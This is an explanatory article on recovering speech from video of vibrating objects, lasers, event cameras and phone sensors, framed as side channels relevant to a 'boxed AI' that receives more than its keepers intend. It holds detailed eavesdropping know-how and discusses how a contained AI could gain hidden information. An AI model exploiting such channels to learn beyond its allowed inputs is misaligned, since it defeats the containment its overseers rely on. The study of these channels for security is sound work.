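# Recovering sound and other hidden signals from sensors not built to record them

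## What a sensor records besides what it was built for

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a measurement that a computer can store. Engineers design each kind for one quantity: a microphone for sound in air, a gyroscope for rotation, a camera for light. Outside the laboratory, these quantities affect one another. Speech makes the air pressure fluctuate, which pushes on everything in the room. A bag of chips near someone speaking trembles by less than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre), and a camera filming the bag records the movement. In *The Visual Microphone*, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) recovered comprehensible speech from such footage. MIT News put the movements at about a tenth of a micrometre, or five thousandths of a pixel in a close-up.

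The route from voice to bag to video is a side channel, a physical path that carries information to an observer although nobody built it to do so. The term comes from computer security, where it usually means a leak out of a working machine. In 1943, for instance, an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed that an encrypting teletype produced spikes on an oscilloscope, and that the decrypted text could be read from them. With sensors, information more often leaks into the device. The observer has the sensor's data, which contain traces of things the designer never intended it to record.

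A boxed AI is an AI system that its keepers run on an isolated computer and that receives only the inputs they allow. These cases are relevant to boxed AI because keepers choose an input for what it is meant to carry, such as a picture or a temperature reading, but the system receives everything the sensor recorded.

### From a physical quantity to a number

*SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor weaknesses for the February 2026 NDSS security symposium, divides a modern sensor into a transducer, conditioning circuits, a communication interface and a power supply. The transducer turns the physical quantity into an electrical signal. In a phone's accelerometer, it is a tiny silicon mass on springs. When the phone speeds up, the mass lags behind, and this shift changes a voltage. The voltage is weak and noisy, so an amplifier enlarges it and a filter removes unwanted frequencies.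 A digitiser (an analogue-to-digital converter) then measures what is left at regular intervals and records each result as a whole number.

An unwanted quantity can get in at almost any of these points. The mass on its springs moves whenever something shakes it, including a loudspeaker in the same case. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026) describes how speech from a phone's loudspeaker bends the chassis and circuit board, so that some of the vibration reaches the gyroscope, by an amount that varies with axis and frequency. Wires leading to the amplifier act as antennas, most efficiently when their length is about a quarter of the radio signal's wavelength, which is 75 centimetres for FM radio near 100 MHz. Filters do not cut off sharply, so a strong signal outside the permitted band still leaks through. Ripples in the supply voltage can also shift the output. The digitiser outputs a single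 number, which doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

### Sampling and aliasing

A sensor's sampling rate is the number of measurements it takes each second, in hertz (Hz). Software can pass on far fewer measurements than the chip is able to take. *Gyrophone* (Michalevsky, Nakibly and Boneh, 2014) listed phone gyroscopes from one maker that could sample at up to 8,000 Hz and from another at up to 800 Hz. At the time, Android gave apps 200 readings a second and iOS gave them 100.

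The highest frequency a sensor can represent is half its sampling rate, called the Nyquist limit. As *Introduction to the Analysis of Low-Frequency Gravitational Wave Data* explains, if a signal contains nothing above some frequency, sampling at twice that frequency captures it completely, including its values between the samples. A sensor read 200 times a second can thus represent frequencies up to 100 Hz, which excludes most of speech. *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* (2025), a study of the optical sensors in computer mice, calculates that 91% of English phonemes (the distinct sounds of the language) fall within the 4,000 Hz limit of a sensor sampling at 8,000 Hz, and 80% within the 2,000 Hz limit of one sampling at 4,000 Hz. The sounds of f, s and th lie above both limits. These percentages are upper bounds because they follow from the sampling theorem alone and don't account for noise.

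Frequencies above the limit appear in the data as false lower frequencies, an effect called aliasing. For example, a sensor that samples at 200 Hz takes a sample every five milliseconds. In that time, a 230 Hz tone completes 1.15 cycles and a 30 Hz tone completes 0.15. The samples cannot show the extra whole cycle, so the 230 Hz tone appears at 30 Hz. In general, a tone of frequency f, sampled at rate R, appears at |f − kR|, where k is the whole number nearest to f/R.

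Many tones share the same alias. *Information theory, Signal Analysis and Inverse Problem* (2024) shows that sinusoids of 0.5, 99.5, 100.5 and 200.5 Hz become identical when sampled at 100 Hz. When speech is sampled at 200 Hz, the ten 100 Hz-wide bands between 0 and 1,000 Hz land on top of one another, according to *Your Camera Can Hear You*. No calculation on the samples alone can separate them.

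An observer who knows which signals were possible can identify an aliased one much more easily. Each key on a phone keypad plays a fixed pair of tones, which for "1" are 697 and 1,209 Hz. Sampled at 200 Hz, this pair appears at 97 and 9 Hz, and anyone who knows the sampling rate can calculate the aliases for every key in advance. *Touchtone leakage attacks via smartphone sensors* (2021) makes this point and adds that lowering the sampling rate moves the aliases without removing them. At 100 Hz, the same key produces aliases at 3 and 9 Hz. Filtering the samples in software also does little to remove the aliases, unless the cutoff is so low that the filter removes much of the motion the sensor is meant to measure.

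The reliable way to prevent aliasing is to place an analogue filter ahead of the digitiser, because frequencies above the Nyquist limit must be removed before sampling. Some devices lack this filter, and *WearID* (2020) gives this as the reason that accelerometers in wearable devices, which are limited to 200 readings a second, respond to sound far above 100 Hz.

### Noise, rounding and transfer functions

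The usefulness of a trace in the data depends on how strong it is relative to the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures this, usually in decibels (dB), as ten times the base-10 logarithm of signal power divided by noise power. At 0 dB the signal and noise are equally strong, and at 20 dB the signal has a hundred times the power of the noise, or ten times its amplitude. Side channels tend to have a low SNR. Michalevsky and colleagues called gyroscopes lousy microphones and gave a very low SNR as one reason.

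Averaging many readings can recover a signal even when each reading has a poor signal-to-noise ratio. If the noise varies randomly from one reading to the next while the signal stays the same, averaging n readings reduces the noise by a factor of √n. Ten thousand readings reduce it a hundredfold, which improves the ratio by 40 dB. The readings can be taken one after another or all at once, and a camera takes hundreds of thousands in every frame, one for each pixel.

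Quantisation is the rounding a digitiser does when it turns a voltage into a whole number. An 8-bit digitiser has 256 steps. Suppose one pixel sits on the edge between a dark area, at step 50, and a bright one, at step 200. If the edge moves by five thousandths of a pixel, the brightness changes by 0.75 of a step, so the reading from a pixel without noise might well stay the same. Noise makes the reading flip between neighbouring steps. The share of readings on the higher step follows the true brightness, so averaging many readings recovers a change smaller than a single step. Audio engineers deliberately add a little noise, called dither, for this reason. Rounding therefore doesn't set a strict limit on how small a change an observer can recover, but it does increase the number of readings needed.

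The object and the sensor both reshape the signal. A transfer function describes how strongly something passes on each frequency that reaches it. For a vibrating object, Davis and colleagues write the relation as D(f) ≈ A(f) × S(f), where D is the object's movement at frequency f, A is its transfer function, and S is the sound. If A is ten times smaller at 1,000 Hz than at 100 Hz, two equally loud tones leave traces that differ by 20 dB. Most everyday objects respond more weakly to higher frequencies, but the decline isn't smooth because each object also resonates at its own frequencies.

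Someone who has measured A beforehand, say by playing a known tone that sweeps across the range, can divide it out and restore the balance of the original sound. But boosting the 1,000 Hz tone tenfold also boosts the sensor's noise at 1,000 Hz tenfold, so the recovered sound is more faithful in tone but the SNR at that frequency does not improve. Division also cannot restore frequencies that the object barely passed on.

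### Mappings the designer did not intend

To organize a field of scattered demonstrations, Xiao and colleagues treat a sensor as a mapping from physical inputs to digital outputs. The in-band mapping is the intended one, such as a microphone turning audible sound into a recording. Every other route from the physical world to the output, or back out of the sensor, is an out-of-band mapping. "Band" here means the sensor's whole intended scope, not just a range of frequencies.

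In an out-of-range mapping, a sensor responds to the kind of quantity it was built to measure, but at a strength or frequency its designer did not plan for. This can happen through aliasing or through nonlinearity, which matters for microphones. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input by a constant, but a real one also adds a small term proportional to the square of the input. If the input contains ultrasonic tones at 40,000 and 41,000 Hz, the squared term contains a tone at their difference, 1,000 Hz, which is audible in the recording even though nobody in the room could have heard either original tone.

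In a cross-field mapping, a sensor responds to a different kind of quantity from the one it was built to measure. *Light Commands* (2020) demonstrates this by making a microphone respond to light. The experimenters varied the current through a blue laser diode so that its brightness rose and fell 1,000 times a second, and aimed the beam at the opening of a small microphone. The microphone produced a 1,000 Hz sine wave without noticeable distortion. Xiao and colleagues trace the effect through a chain of conversions, from light to heat, from heat to movement, and from movement to an electrical signal. They generalise this into a grid of seven kinds of quantity (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical), in which each cell stands for the conversion of one kind into another. A sensor can pick up a quantity if a chain of workable conversions leads from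 that quantity to an electrical signal. Cross-field mappings also run outward, as when a sensor's wiring radiates a faint copy of its signal.

Designers seldom learn of these routes from their own tests, because manufacturers check accuracy with in-band signals. According to the survey, datasheets usually leave out-of-band responses undocumented. These routes may not all matter in practice. A conversion may be possible in theory but far too inefficient to use, and no one has yet exploited several of the survey's entries, including heat.

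The scheme of Xiao and colleagues excludes privacy attacks that use a sensor's intended function, such as eavesdropping by radar and inferring keystrokes from motion sensors or microphones. It includes the recovery of speech from motion sensors, because there sound enters a device built to measure movement. By the same rule, it would seem to exclude the recovery of speech from the chip bag, because the camera recorded visible light at ordinary brightness, as its maker intended, and the light already carried the speech. The scheme and its remedies therefore cover only some of the documented cases. A better filter or shield can keep sound out of a gyroscope, but no filter can keep the bag's movement out of a picture of the bag.

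### The laser microphone

Engineers built instruments to read sound from distant surfaces long before anyone recovered speech from ordinary video. Leon Theremin, the Russian inventor of the theremin, developed one of the first, the Buran system, while a prisoner in a secret Soviet laboratory. It was in use by 1947, well before the laser existed. The trade publication RF Globalnet (2025) describes it as an active system that used infrared beams to detect the vibrations of window glass. Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw Soviet state security, had it used against the American, British and French embassies in Moscow.

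An ordinary microphone has a thin diaphragm that moves with the sound, and it converts that movement into a voltage. A laser microphone uses an existing object, such as a window or a picture on the wall, as its diaphragm. The most basic type, according to Davis and colleagues, measures the phase of the reflected light, which is the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives. If the surface moves away by a tenth of a micrometre, the light travels two tenths further. That is about a third of a wavelength for a red laser, so it is quite easy to detect. But because phase repeats with every cycle, larger movements are ambiguous. A laser Doppler vibrometer avoids this problem by measuring velocity. Light that bounces off a moving surface changes frequency in proportion to the surface's speed. For a surface that vibrates at 300 Hz, moving a tenth of a micrometre either way, the shift peaks at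 roughly 600 Hz, on a wave that oscillates some 470 trillion times a second. The instrument detects this small change by mixing the returning light with a reference beam and measuring the difference in frequency between the two.

Simpler versions also work. *EveGuard* (2024), a study of defences against such eavesdropping, aimed a laser at tinfoil near a loudspeaker and recorded only the brightness of the reflection. This recovered intelligible speech, though the response was weaker at most frequencies than that of a small radar. *Hearing the Room Through the Shape of the Drum* (2026) uses a more elaborate method. It measures a grid of laser points on one surface and models the movement as a sum of vibration modes, the patterns in which that surface naturally vibrates. This amounts to estimating part of the transfer function from the recording itself. The paper reports consistently better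 sound than the methods it compares against, but notes that real objects depart from its linear model.

All of these methods are active because they send light at the target. This produces a strong signal, but the laser and receiver must be in the right place relative to a surface that reflects well. The beam can also be blocked. In *Eavesdropping Through a Wall*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a *New Scientist* report that drawing the curtains is enough to defeat a laser aimed at a window, which is why the system in that report used microwaves instead. A passive method gives off nothing that a target could detect, but it has to rely on whatever light the scene provides.

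## Sound from high-speed video of everyday objects

The visual microphone recovers sound from video, without a laser. Davis and colleagues filmed an object near a source of sound with a high-speed camera and calculated from each frame how far the object had moved since the start of the video. Playing these measurements through a loudspeaker produces a version of the original sound. The frame rate acts as the sampling rate, so video at 2,200 frames a second can represent sound up to 1,100 Hz. That range includes the pitch of a voice and the lowest of the resonances that distinguish vowels, but not the hiss of an s or an f.

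The movements were mostly between a hundredth and a thousandth of a pixel, too small to see, and the change in any one pixel is usually smaller than its noise. The method works because it measures these movements through the phase of patterns in the picture and combines measurements from a very large number of pixels.

### Measuring movement through phase

Suppose a picture has vertical stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave, repeating every eight pixels. Sliding the stripes sideways by eight pixels changes their phase by a full cycle, or 2π radians, and the picture looks the same as before. A slide of d pixels changes the phase by 2πd/8, so a slide of 0.005 pixels changes it by about 0.004 radians, or a fifth of a degree.

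This calculation works even when the stripes move by less than a pixel. When they shift slightly, the pixels on one side of each stripe get a little brighter and those on the other side a little darker, and the phase can be calculated from the combined brightness of neighbouring pixels. As long as the pattern is coarse enough for the camera's pixel spacing to capture, the precision with which it can be located depends on noise rather than on that spacing.

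Phase is a better guide to movement than brightness alone, because brightness also depends on contrast. Bold stripes that move a short way and faint stripes that move further can produce the same change in a pixel's brightness, but their phase changes differ. Phase also stays the same when a lamp flickers, because flicker brightens or dims the whole pattern without moving it.

Real objects aren't covered in regular stripes, so Davis and colleagues first pass each frame through a set of filters called a complex steerable pyramid. It splits the picture into sub-bands, each of which holds the detail of one size (the scale) running in one direction (the orientation). The experiments used four scales and two orientations. Each filter is a small ripple, a few cycles of a wave that fades out towards its edges, and so it responds to a patch of the picture rather than to the whole. The filters come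 in pairs. One has a crest at its centre, and the other is the same ripple shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If c and s are the responses of such a pair at one position, then

a = √(c² + s²) and φ = the angle whose tangent is s/c.

The amplitude a shows how much texture of that size and direction the picture contains at that position, and φ is its local phase. The algorithm then subtracts the phase at the same position in a reference frame t₀, usually the first of the video:

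Δφ(t) = φ(t) − φ(t₀).

For small movements, this difference is approximately proportional to how far the texture moves along the filter's direction. A shift of more than half a ripple would be ambiguous, as with the simplest laser microphone, but shifts of a hundredth of a pixel are far too small to cause this problem.

### From many pixels to one signal

Within each sub-band, the algorithm adds up the phase changes from all positions, weighting each by its squared amplitude:

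Φ(t) = Σ a² × Δφ(t), summed over all positions in the sub-band.

A blank patch has no texture to locate, so its phase is nearly random, and weighting by the squared amplitude, a², almost removes it. The amplitude is squared because camera noise of a given size shifts the phase by an angle proportional to 1/a, which gives the phase a variance proportional to 1/a². The least noisy average weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, which here is proportional to a², so a position with twice the amplitude counts four times as much.

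This leaves one signal for each combination of scale and orientation. Adding them directly could cancel the sound. If an object trembles along a diagonal, the horizontal filters may show a positive shift at the moment when the vertical ones show a negative shift, and the sum stays constant. The algorithm therefore slides each signal in time until it correlates best with one chosen as the reference, and only then adds them:

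ŝ(t) = Σ Φᵢ(t − tᵢ), summed over all the sub-bands i,

where tᵢ is the best delay for sub-band i. For a steady 200 Hz tone, a delay of 2.5 milliseconds (half a cycle) brings two opposed signals into step. Speech contains many frequencies at once, and no single delay is half a cycle for all of them.

A similar problem affects the sum over pixels, which treats the object as if it moved in one piece. In *Hearing the Room Through the Shape of the Drum*, experimenters used a laser to measure a drumhead at a hundred points and found two that moved in opposite directions at 198 Hz but together at 411 Hz. Averaging the two suppressed the 198 Hz part of the sound. Giving each point its own delay before averaging reduced the noise but still lost many of the higher frequencies. In the same tests, a single point on a bag of chips gave excellent sound, so the loss matters most for stiff objects with strong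 resonances. By keeping the positions separate, Davis and colleagues mapped how a latex drumhead vibrated at its resonances, and the patterns closely matched the theoretical ones.

The combined signal still contains noise, much of it at low frequencies unrelated to the sound. A high-pass filter removes everything below a cutoff of 20 to 100 Hz, in most cases a twentieth of the Nyquist limit. To get an accurate waveform, Davis and colleagues then used spectral subtraction, which estimates how much noise each frequency contains and subtracts it. To make speech intelligible, they instead used an enhancement method that takes human hearing into account when it estimates the clean signal.

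### How movement, pixels and noise trade off

In simulations, the quality of the recovered sound followed a simple rule:

SNR ∝ D × √n / σ,

where D is the movement in pixels, n the number of pixels that cover the object, and σ the noise in the image. SNR here is a ratio of amplitudes, so doubling it adds 6 dB. The movement in pixels is the real movement multiplied by the magnification and by the cosine of the angle between the movement and the image plane. Movement straight towards the camera therefore hardly registers.

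In a test of the rule on real objects, the camera stood about two metres away and recorded frames of 400 by 480 pixels, at a magnification of 17.8 pixels per millimetre. If a surface moves by 0.3 micrometres, its image moves by 0.0003 × 17.8, or about 0.005 of a pixel. Suppose, for illustration, that the displacement measured at each pixel has a noise of half a pixel. The noise is then about a hundred times the movement, an SNR of −39 dB. If all 192,000 pixels in the frame had texture and their noise were independent, averaging them would reduce the noise to 0.5/√192,000, or about 0.001 of a pixel. The movement would then be nearly five times the noise, an SNR of 13 dB from a single frame.

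The real gain from averaging is smaller, because plain areas of a wrapper contribute little and neighbouring filters overlap, so their noise is partly shared. If the frame had the equivalent of only 1,920 independent pixels, the noise in the average would be 0.011 of a pixel, twice the movement. A tone could still be detectable because it lasts for many frames, and averaging over time also reduces noise.

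By the same rule, moving the camera twice as far away with the same lens cuts the SNR by 12 dB, because the movement in pixels halves and the object covers a quarter as many pixels. A sound that is 20 dB quieter moves the object a tenth as far, and making up for that with pixels alone would take a hundred times as many.

### Which objects worked

In their laboratory experiments, Davis and colleagues put each object on a heavy optical plate and the loudspeaker on a separate stand, so that vibrations couldn't reach the object through the furniture. Photography lamps lit the scene, and the camera stood between half a metre and two metres away. The sounds were loud, ranging from 80 dB, the level of an actor projecting from a stage, to 110 dB, the level of a jet engine 100 metres away.

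In one series of experiments, a camera filmed objects at 2,200 frames a second while a tone rose from 100 to 1,000 Hz over five seconds. A brick served as the control because it is too heavy and rigid to respond much to sound. A clear tone recovered from the brick would have meant that the camera or the table was shaking. The brick gave only a weak signal at low frequencies. A candy wrapper, a foil container, a piece of cardboard and a mug of water all gave much stronger signals, and the lighter objects tended to preserve high frequencies better. For the water, the camera filmed the side of a clear mug with a logo printed just below the waterline. Movements of the water's surface changed how it bent and reflected the light, which made it possible to recover the tone from the video.

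Davis and colleagues also used a laser Doppler vibrometer to measure how far ten objects moved in response to sound. With a 300 Hz tone, the plotted movements stayed below 0.7 micrometres even at 95 dB. The bag of chips moved most and a teapot least, and a tissue box, a rose and a foam cup were among those in between. For most of the objects, movement rose in proportion to sound pressure. An object that responded out of proportion would add false tones to the sound.

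The loss at higher frequencies could be steep. In one set of videos, the image of the bag moved by 0.029 of a pixel at 100 Hz, 0.006 at 300 Hz and 0.005 at 500 Hz, a drop of 15 dB from 100 to 500 Hz. The foil container moved slightly more at 300 Hz than at 100 Hz.

### How well speech came through

For the main speech tests, Davis and colleagues played six recorded sentences, two each from one woman and two men, near a bag of chips. They filmed the bag at 700 by 700 pixels and 2,200 frames a second while a laser vibrometer measured its vibrations. They scored the speech recovered by each method with an automatic measure of intelligibility, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares short stretches of the recovered speech with the original. The video scored between 0.59 and 0.77, and the laser between 0.68 and 0.76. The laser did better on five of the six sentences, mostly by a small margin. The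 widest gap was on one man's sentence, at 0.59 for the video and 0.73 for the laser.

This comparison favors the camera more than it may appear to, because the laser's signal was sampled at the same rate as the video. Such instruments can measure much faster, so the test excluded the higher frequencies where a laser would have had the advantage. However, the laser needed reflective tape on the bag, and its signal was much worse without it. The scores do not measure the share of words a listener would understand, and the paper reports no formal listening test.

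In another test, a man recited "Mary had a little lamb" near the bag while the camera ran at 20,000 frames a second. The recovered sound included some of the higher frequencies of his voice, with more noise. Davis and colleagues could still understand the words, but they knew the rhyme, which makes noisy speech much easier to follow. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well an unprepared listener would understand an unfamiliar sentence.

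The best-known experiment took place outside these controlled conditions. A bag of chips lay on the floor, lit only by sunlight, while someone nearby recited the same rhyme and added "Welcome to SIGGRAPH!", referring to a computer graphics conference. The camera stood outside, behind thick soundproof glass, three to four metres from the bag. It recorded 400 by 480 pixels at 4,000 frames a second through a 400 mm telephoto lens. The recovered speech was noisy but comprehensible.

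Measuring the bag's transfer function beforehand helped only a little. Davis and colleagues estimated it from the rising tone. Inverting it fully was too sensitive to noise, so they applied a coarser correction, with a setting they tuned by hand on one of the woman's sentences. The SNR rose by 0.3 to 3.5 dB for five of the six sentences and fell by 2.9 dB for the other.

Recovered speech can be useful even when it is hard to understand. Davis and colleagues recovered five speech samples from video of a tissue box and a foil container. The words were difficult to make out, but a standard pitch detector found the pitch of each voice, which was enough to tell men from women. In another example, some listeners recognised a song although they couldn't make out its lyrics. Working out how many people are in a room, or whether anyone is speaking, can be done with a far weaker signal than transcribing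 what they say.

### What the method needs

A high frame rate requires bright light because it leaves less time to expose each frame. At 2,200 frames a second, an exposure can last at most 455 microseconds, and at 20,000 frames a second, at most 50. The faster recording also had smaller frames, 192 by 192 pixels instead of 700 by 700. By the scaling rule, the loss of pixels alone lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by 11 dB. High frequencies are therefore harder to recover, both because objects respond to them weakly and because the cameras fast enough to record them produce noisier images.

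The sound must also be loud or close to the object. Ordinary conversation is around 60 dB, well below the level of the loudspeaker tests, although Davis and colleagues list the soundproof-glass recording among their quieter experiments. On their project page, they decline to name a maximum distance because it depends on the object's material and texture, the loudness, the lighting and the magnification. They also say there that sound is unlikely to be recovered from old silent films, which have poor image quality and ran at 12 to 26 frames a second. Those frame rates put the Nyquist limit at 13 Hz or less, below the range of human hearing. This limit does not apply in the same way to a modern camera that captures its rows one after another, and the 2014 paper includes one test with such a camera at 60 frames a second.

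Processing time has become less of an obstacle. In 2014, each video typically took two to three hours on a workstation with two processors. *EvMic* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that its own version of the algorithm took about 12 minutes on a recent desktop processor, though the videos were simulated and had smaller frames.

*Hearing the Room Through the Shape of the Drum*, published in April 2026, calls passive methods "generally impractical" because the motion sound causes in objects is so small in standard video. That is a reasonable description of everyday use. The soundproof-glass experiment succeeded, but it used a scientific camera, a long lens and a bag that responds unusually well to sound.

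### Event cameras

Much of the recent work replaces the high-speed camera with an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of frames. Each pixel independently sends a signal, called an event, whenever its brightness has changed by more than a set proportion. Each event is timed to within about a microsecond, and parts of the picture that stay the same produce almost no data, so the camera can follow fast vibrations without recording thousands of nearly identical pictures.

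Event cameras can miss very small movements because a pixel may produce nothing if the change in brightness stays below its threshold. In an ordinary camera, a change smaller than one brightness step still shifts the average of many noisy readings. Yin and colleagues express the size of the change as the movement multiplied by the brightness gradient, which is how sharply the picture changes from one point to the next. Sound determines the movement, but an experimenter can increase the gradient by projecting bright dots onto the object, so several of the new systems use a laser.

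*Event2Audio* (Cai, Galor and colleagues, 2025) used a weak green laser aimed at the target. Laser light that bounces off a rough surface forms a grainy pattern called speckle, because light from different microscopic parts of the surface interferes. When the surface tilts slightly, the pattern shifts sideways, and a lens set slightly out of focus enlarges the shift enough for the event camera to track it. Cai and colleagues repeated the chip-bag experiment with the audio from 2014 and compared their results with those of earlier methods, including an event camera without a laser and a laser system with two conventional cameras.

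| Method | Laser | Intelligibility (0 to 1) | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed video, Davis and colleagues | No | 0.44 | 2–3 hours |
| Earlier event camera | No | 0.15 | Real time |
| Two conventional cameras | Yes | 0.73 | 54 minutes |
| Event camera, Cai and colleagues, fast version | Yes | 0.79 | Near real time |
| Event camera, Cai and colleagues, slower version | Yes | 0.81 | 1.5 minutes |

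The set-ups differed, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison is difficult. Their system also relied on a patch of reflective tape. The original method's score of 0.44 is well below the 0.59 to 0.77 that Davis and colleagues reported for other sentences, so scores evidently depend heavily on the recording. The gain in speed is more convincing than the exact gain in intelligibility. The system is faster because it has far less data to process, while much of the improvement in sound comes from the laser.

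Speech recovered with a laser can still be poor. Yin and colleagues projected a grid of laser dots and trained a neural network to turn the events into sound. Because real recordings with a known correct answer are hard to obtain, they trained it on about 10,000 simulated segments. On real speech from a chip bag, the network scored 0.38 for intelligibility, compared with 0.29 for an earlier event-based method. The reference was a microphone recording that included the room's echoes, which may have lowered both scores. Yin and colleagues also attribute part of the weak performance to differences between simulated and real events. One network design they tested and rejected produced sound during silent passages. A learned method can fill gaps with sound typical of its training data, so its output needs checking against the measurements in a way that a simple average of phases does not.

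Someone who receives only a finished recording can't go back and shine a laser on the scene, so the passive results are the relevant ones for a boxed AI. These have improved less. *Event Topology-based Visual Microphone for Amplitude and Frequency Reconstruction* (Niwa, Ochiai and Fushimi, 2025) uses an event camera with no added light source. Earlier passive methods of this kind could find the main frequencies of a vibration but not how large it was. The new method groups events that are close together in space and time, takes the centre of each group, and joins the centres into a path that traces the movement.

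Niwa and colleagues tested it on a thin aluminium plate 20 centimetres from the camera, and used a laser vibrometer to record the plate's movement. For a 100 Hz tone that grew louder, the correlation between the recovered waveform and the laser's was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. For a tone that grew quieter it was 0.85, and for speech only 0.46. Two older methods scored 0.08 on the speech. One was the 2014 algorithm, but it ran on pictures assembled from events, in which a pixel's value is a count of changes rather than a brightness. It wasn't designed for such pictures, so its low score isn't evidence of how well it would have done with ordinary high-speed video.

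A mechanical driver shook the plate directly, which is a much easier test than using sound in the air to move it. Each pixel covered 0.12 millimetres of the plate. At that scale, the 0.3 micrometre movement of a chip bag would span 0.0025 of a pixel, and the experiment gives no evidence that the method could detect it. The method also cannot measure movement towards or away from the camera. In a test with two loudspeakers, Niwa and colleagues attached a thin metal rod to each cone to make its vibrations visible. The loudspeakers played at the same time, one at 100 Hz and the other at 120 Hz, and the method separated the two sounds by analysing a different part of the picture for each. A single microphone would have recorded them mixed together.

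### A camera with one pixel

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2025) reduced the hardware further in *Visual microphone based on computational imaging*. They used single-pixel imaging, in which one light detector measures a scene repeatedly, usually through a sequence of known patterns that each let through light from different parts of the scene. A computer then works out the picture, or the movement in it, from these measurements. The method doesn't need a laser, and they used it to detect sound from the vibrations of paper cards and leaves.

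The main advantage of Zhang and colleagues' method is that it produces little data. High-speed video at 700 by 700 pixels and 2,200 frames a second produces about a gigabyte every second, at one byte per pixel. That limits most recordings to short clips, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe their method as suitable for long or continuous measurements. Dhar, in *This microphone picks up sounds by watching them*, reports that the device recovered spoken numbers in Chinese and English and part of Beethoven's *Für Elise*. Spoken numbers are a much easier test than free conversation because they are a small set of familiar words. The device works from about half a metre away and so far only in the laboratory. Xu-Ri Yao, the physicist who led the work, told Dhar that noisy surroundings and scenes with a lot of movement are still the main difficulties.

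## Sound from ordinary cameras

At 60 frames a second, a camera with a global shutter, which exposes every pixel at the same moment, has a Nyquist limit of 30 Hz. This is too low for speech, since even a deep voice has a pitch of around 100 Hz. Most phones have a rolling shutter, which can capture faster vibrations because it exposes and reads the sensor's rows one after another, from top to bottom. Each frame is therefore made up of several hundred thin pictures taken in quick succession. If something in the scene vibrates during the readout, each row captures it in a slightly different position, so a straight vertical edge comes out wavy and the wave records the vibration.

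### One sample per row

Davis and colleagues tried this in 2014 with a Pentax K-01, a consumer camera. They filmed a candy bag near a loudspeaker that was playing James Earl Jones's reading of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Using the phase method, they measured how far each row had shifted sideways, and they assigned the result to the moment

t = nT + yd,

where n is the number of the frame, T the time from the start of one frame to the start of the next, y the number of the row, and d the delay between one row and the next.

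At 60 frames a second, T is 16.7 milliseconds. The delay d was 16 microseconds, so the 720 rows took about 11.5 milliseconds. The sensor then recorded nothing for about 5 milliseconds until the next frame began. Davis and colleagues put the effective sampling rate at 61,920 Hz, or 1,032 rows per frame period. The camera recorded 720 of these, so 312, or 30%, were missing.

Sampling at almost 62,000 Hz can capture frequencies up to about 31,000 Hz (the Nyquist limit), well above human hearing, but the exposure time set a much lower limit. Each row collected light for 1/2000 of a second and so recorded the bag's average position over that time. At 2,000 Hz the bag completes a whole cycle during the exposure, so its movement averages out to zero. At 1,000 Hz the average keeps about 64% of the movement, and at 500 Hz about 90%. Most cameras can shorten the exposure to around a tenth of a millisecond,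 which would raise the limit to 10,000 Hz but collect only a fifth as much light.

To fill the gaps, Davis and colleagues used a 1986 interpolation method by Janssen and two co-authors. It treats each sample as a weighted sum of the samples before it, estimates the weights from the recorded sound, and chooses the missing values that fit best. This works well for a steady vowel, because a voice with a pitch of 200 Hz repeats every 5 milliseconds, so each gap covers one cycle that looks much like its neighbours. The method cannot recover a click that falls entirely inside a gap, because none of the click was recorded.

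Davis and colleagues also placed the camera at right angles to the line between the loudspeaker and the bag, so that the bag moved sideways in the picture. This made the motion easier to measure, because each row of pixels still showed the same strip of the bag, shifted along the row. If the bag had moved up or down, each row would have shown a different strip.

An ordinary camera recording 60 frames a second also has fewer pixels to average, about 1/67 as many each second as a camera recording 4,000 frames a second at the same frame size. If the pixels are equally noisy, its signal-to-noise ratio is 18 dB lower. The 2014 paper gives a spectrogram and an audio clip for this test but no intelligibility score. The test is good evidence that a camera at 60 frames a second can record frequencies of several hundred hertz, but weak evidence that a listener could follow unfamiliar speech.

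### Adding a second camera and a laser

A rolling-shutter frame is hard to decode if the undistorted picture is unknown. In *Dual-Shutter Optical Vibration Sensing*, Sheinin, Chan and colleagues (2022) solved this by filming through the same lens with two cameras. A rolling-shutter camera recorded about 65 frames a second, while a global-shutter camera recorded 134 undistorted reference frames a second.

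For each row of a rolling-shutter frame, their software tries many small sideways and vertical shifts of the reference picture to find the best match. It penalises large differences in shift between neighbouring rows, because a real vibration changes smoothly from row to row. The reference picture has itself moved since the recording began, so the software measures that movement by comparing successive reference frames and adds it. This gives up to 63,000 measurements a second from two slow cameras.

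The method is active, using a 4.5-milliwatt green laser, about as strong as a classroom pointer, to produce speckle on the vibrating surface. A cylindrical lens stretches the speckle from each laser spot into a tall column, so every row of the sensor captures part of it. Several spots can fit side by side in the image, so the system can record several objects at once. In one test, two loudspeakers played at the same time, one with a rising tone and the other with a falling one. A microphone recorded a mixture, while the cameras recorded each loudspeaker separately.

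In the comparison of chip-bag recordings, the laser system with two conventional cameras produced much more intelligible speech than the 2014 video. The speech was still far from natural, scoring 1.14 on a speech-quality scale that runs from about 1 to 4.5, compared with 1.06 for the 2014 video. Sheinin and colleagues put reflective tape on the surfaces in most experiments, although the system can work without it on surfaces that are close and not too dark.

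### Sound that shakes the lens

The methods above all need a vibrating object in view. *Side Eye* (Long, Naghavi and colleagues, 2023) instead uses vibrations in the camera itself. Autofocus and optical image stabilisation both work by moving the lens, so phone makers suspend it on small springs that let it travel about a tenth of a millimetre. When a loudspeaker plays on the same table as the phone, sound travels through the tabletop and shakes the lens relative to the sensor behind it. This shifts the whole image, so the method can work even when the camera is filming only a ceiling.

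The moving lens shifts the image far more than movement of the whole phone would. If the whole phone moves sideways by a distance A, the image of an object at distance D shifts across the sensor by A × f/D, where f is the focal length, about 5 millimetres in a phone. For a ceiling two metres away, that is only A/400. If only the lens moves by A, the image shifts by A × (1 + f/D), which is slightly more than A. Long and colleagues checked this with a 200 Hz tone and a scene 10 centimetres away. The image moved by about 8 pixels, from which they calculated that the lens had moved about 22 micrometres. When they held the lens in place with a magnet, the image moved by less than one pixel. By comparison, the chip bag in the 2014 videos moved by a few hundredths of a pixel at most.

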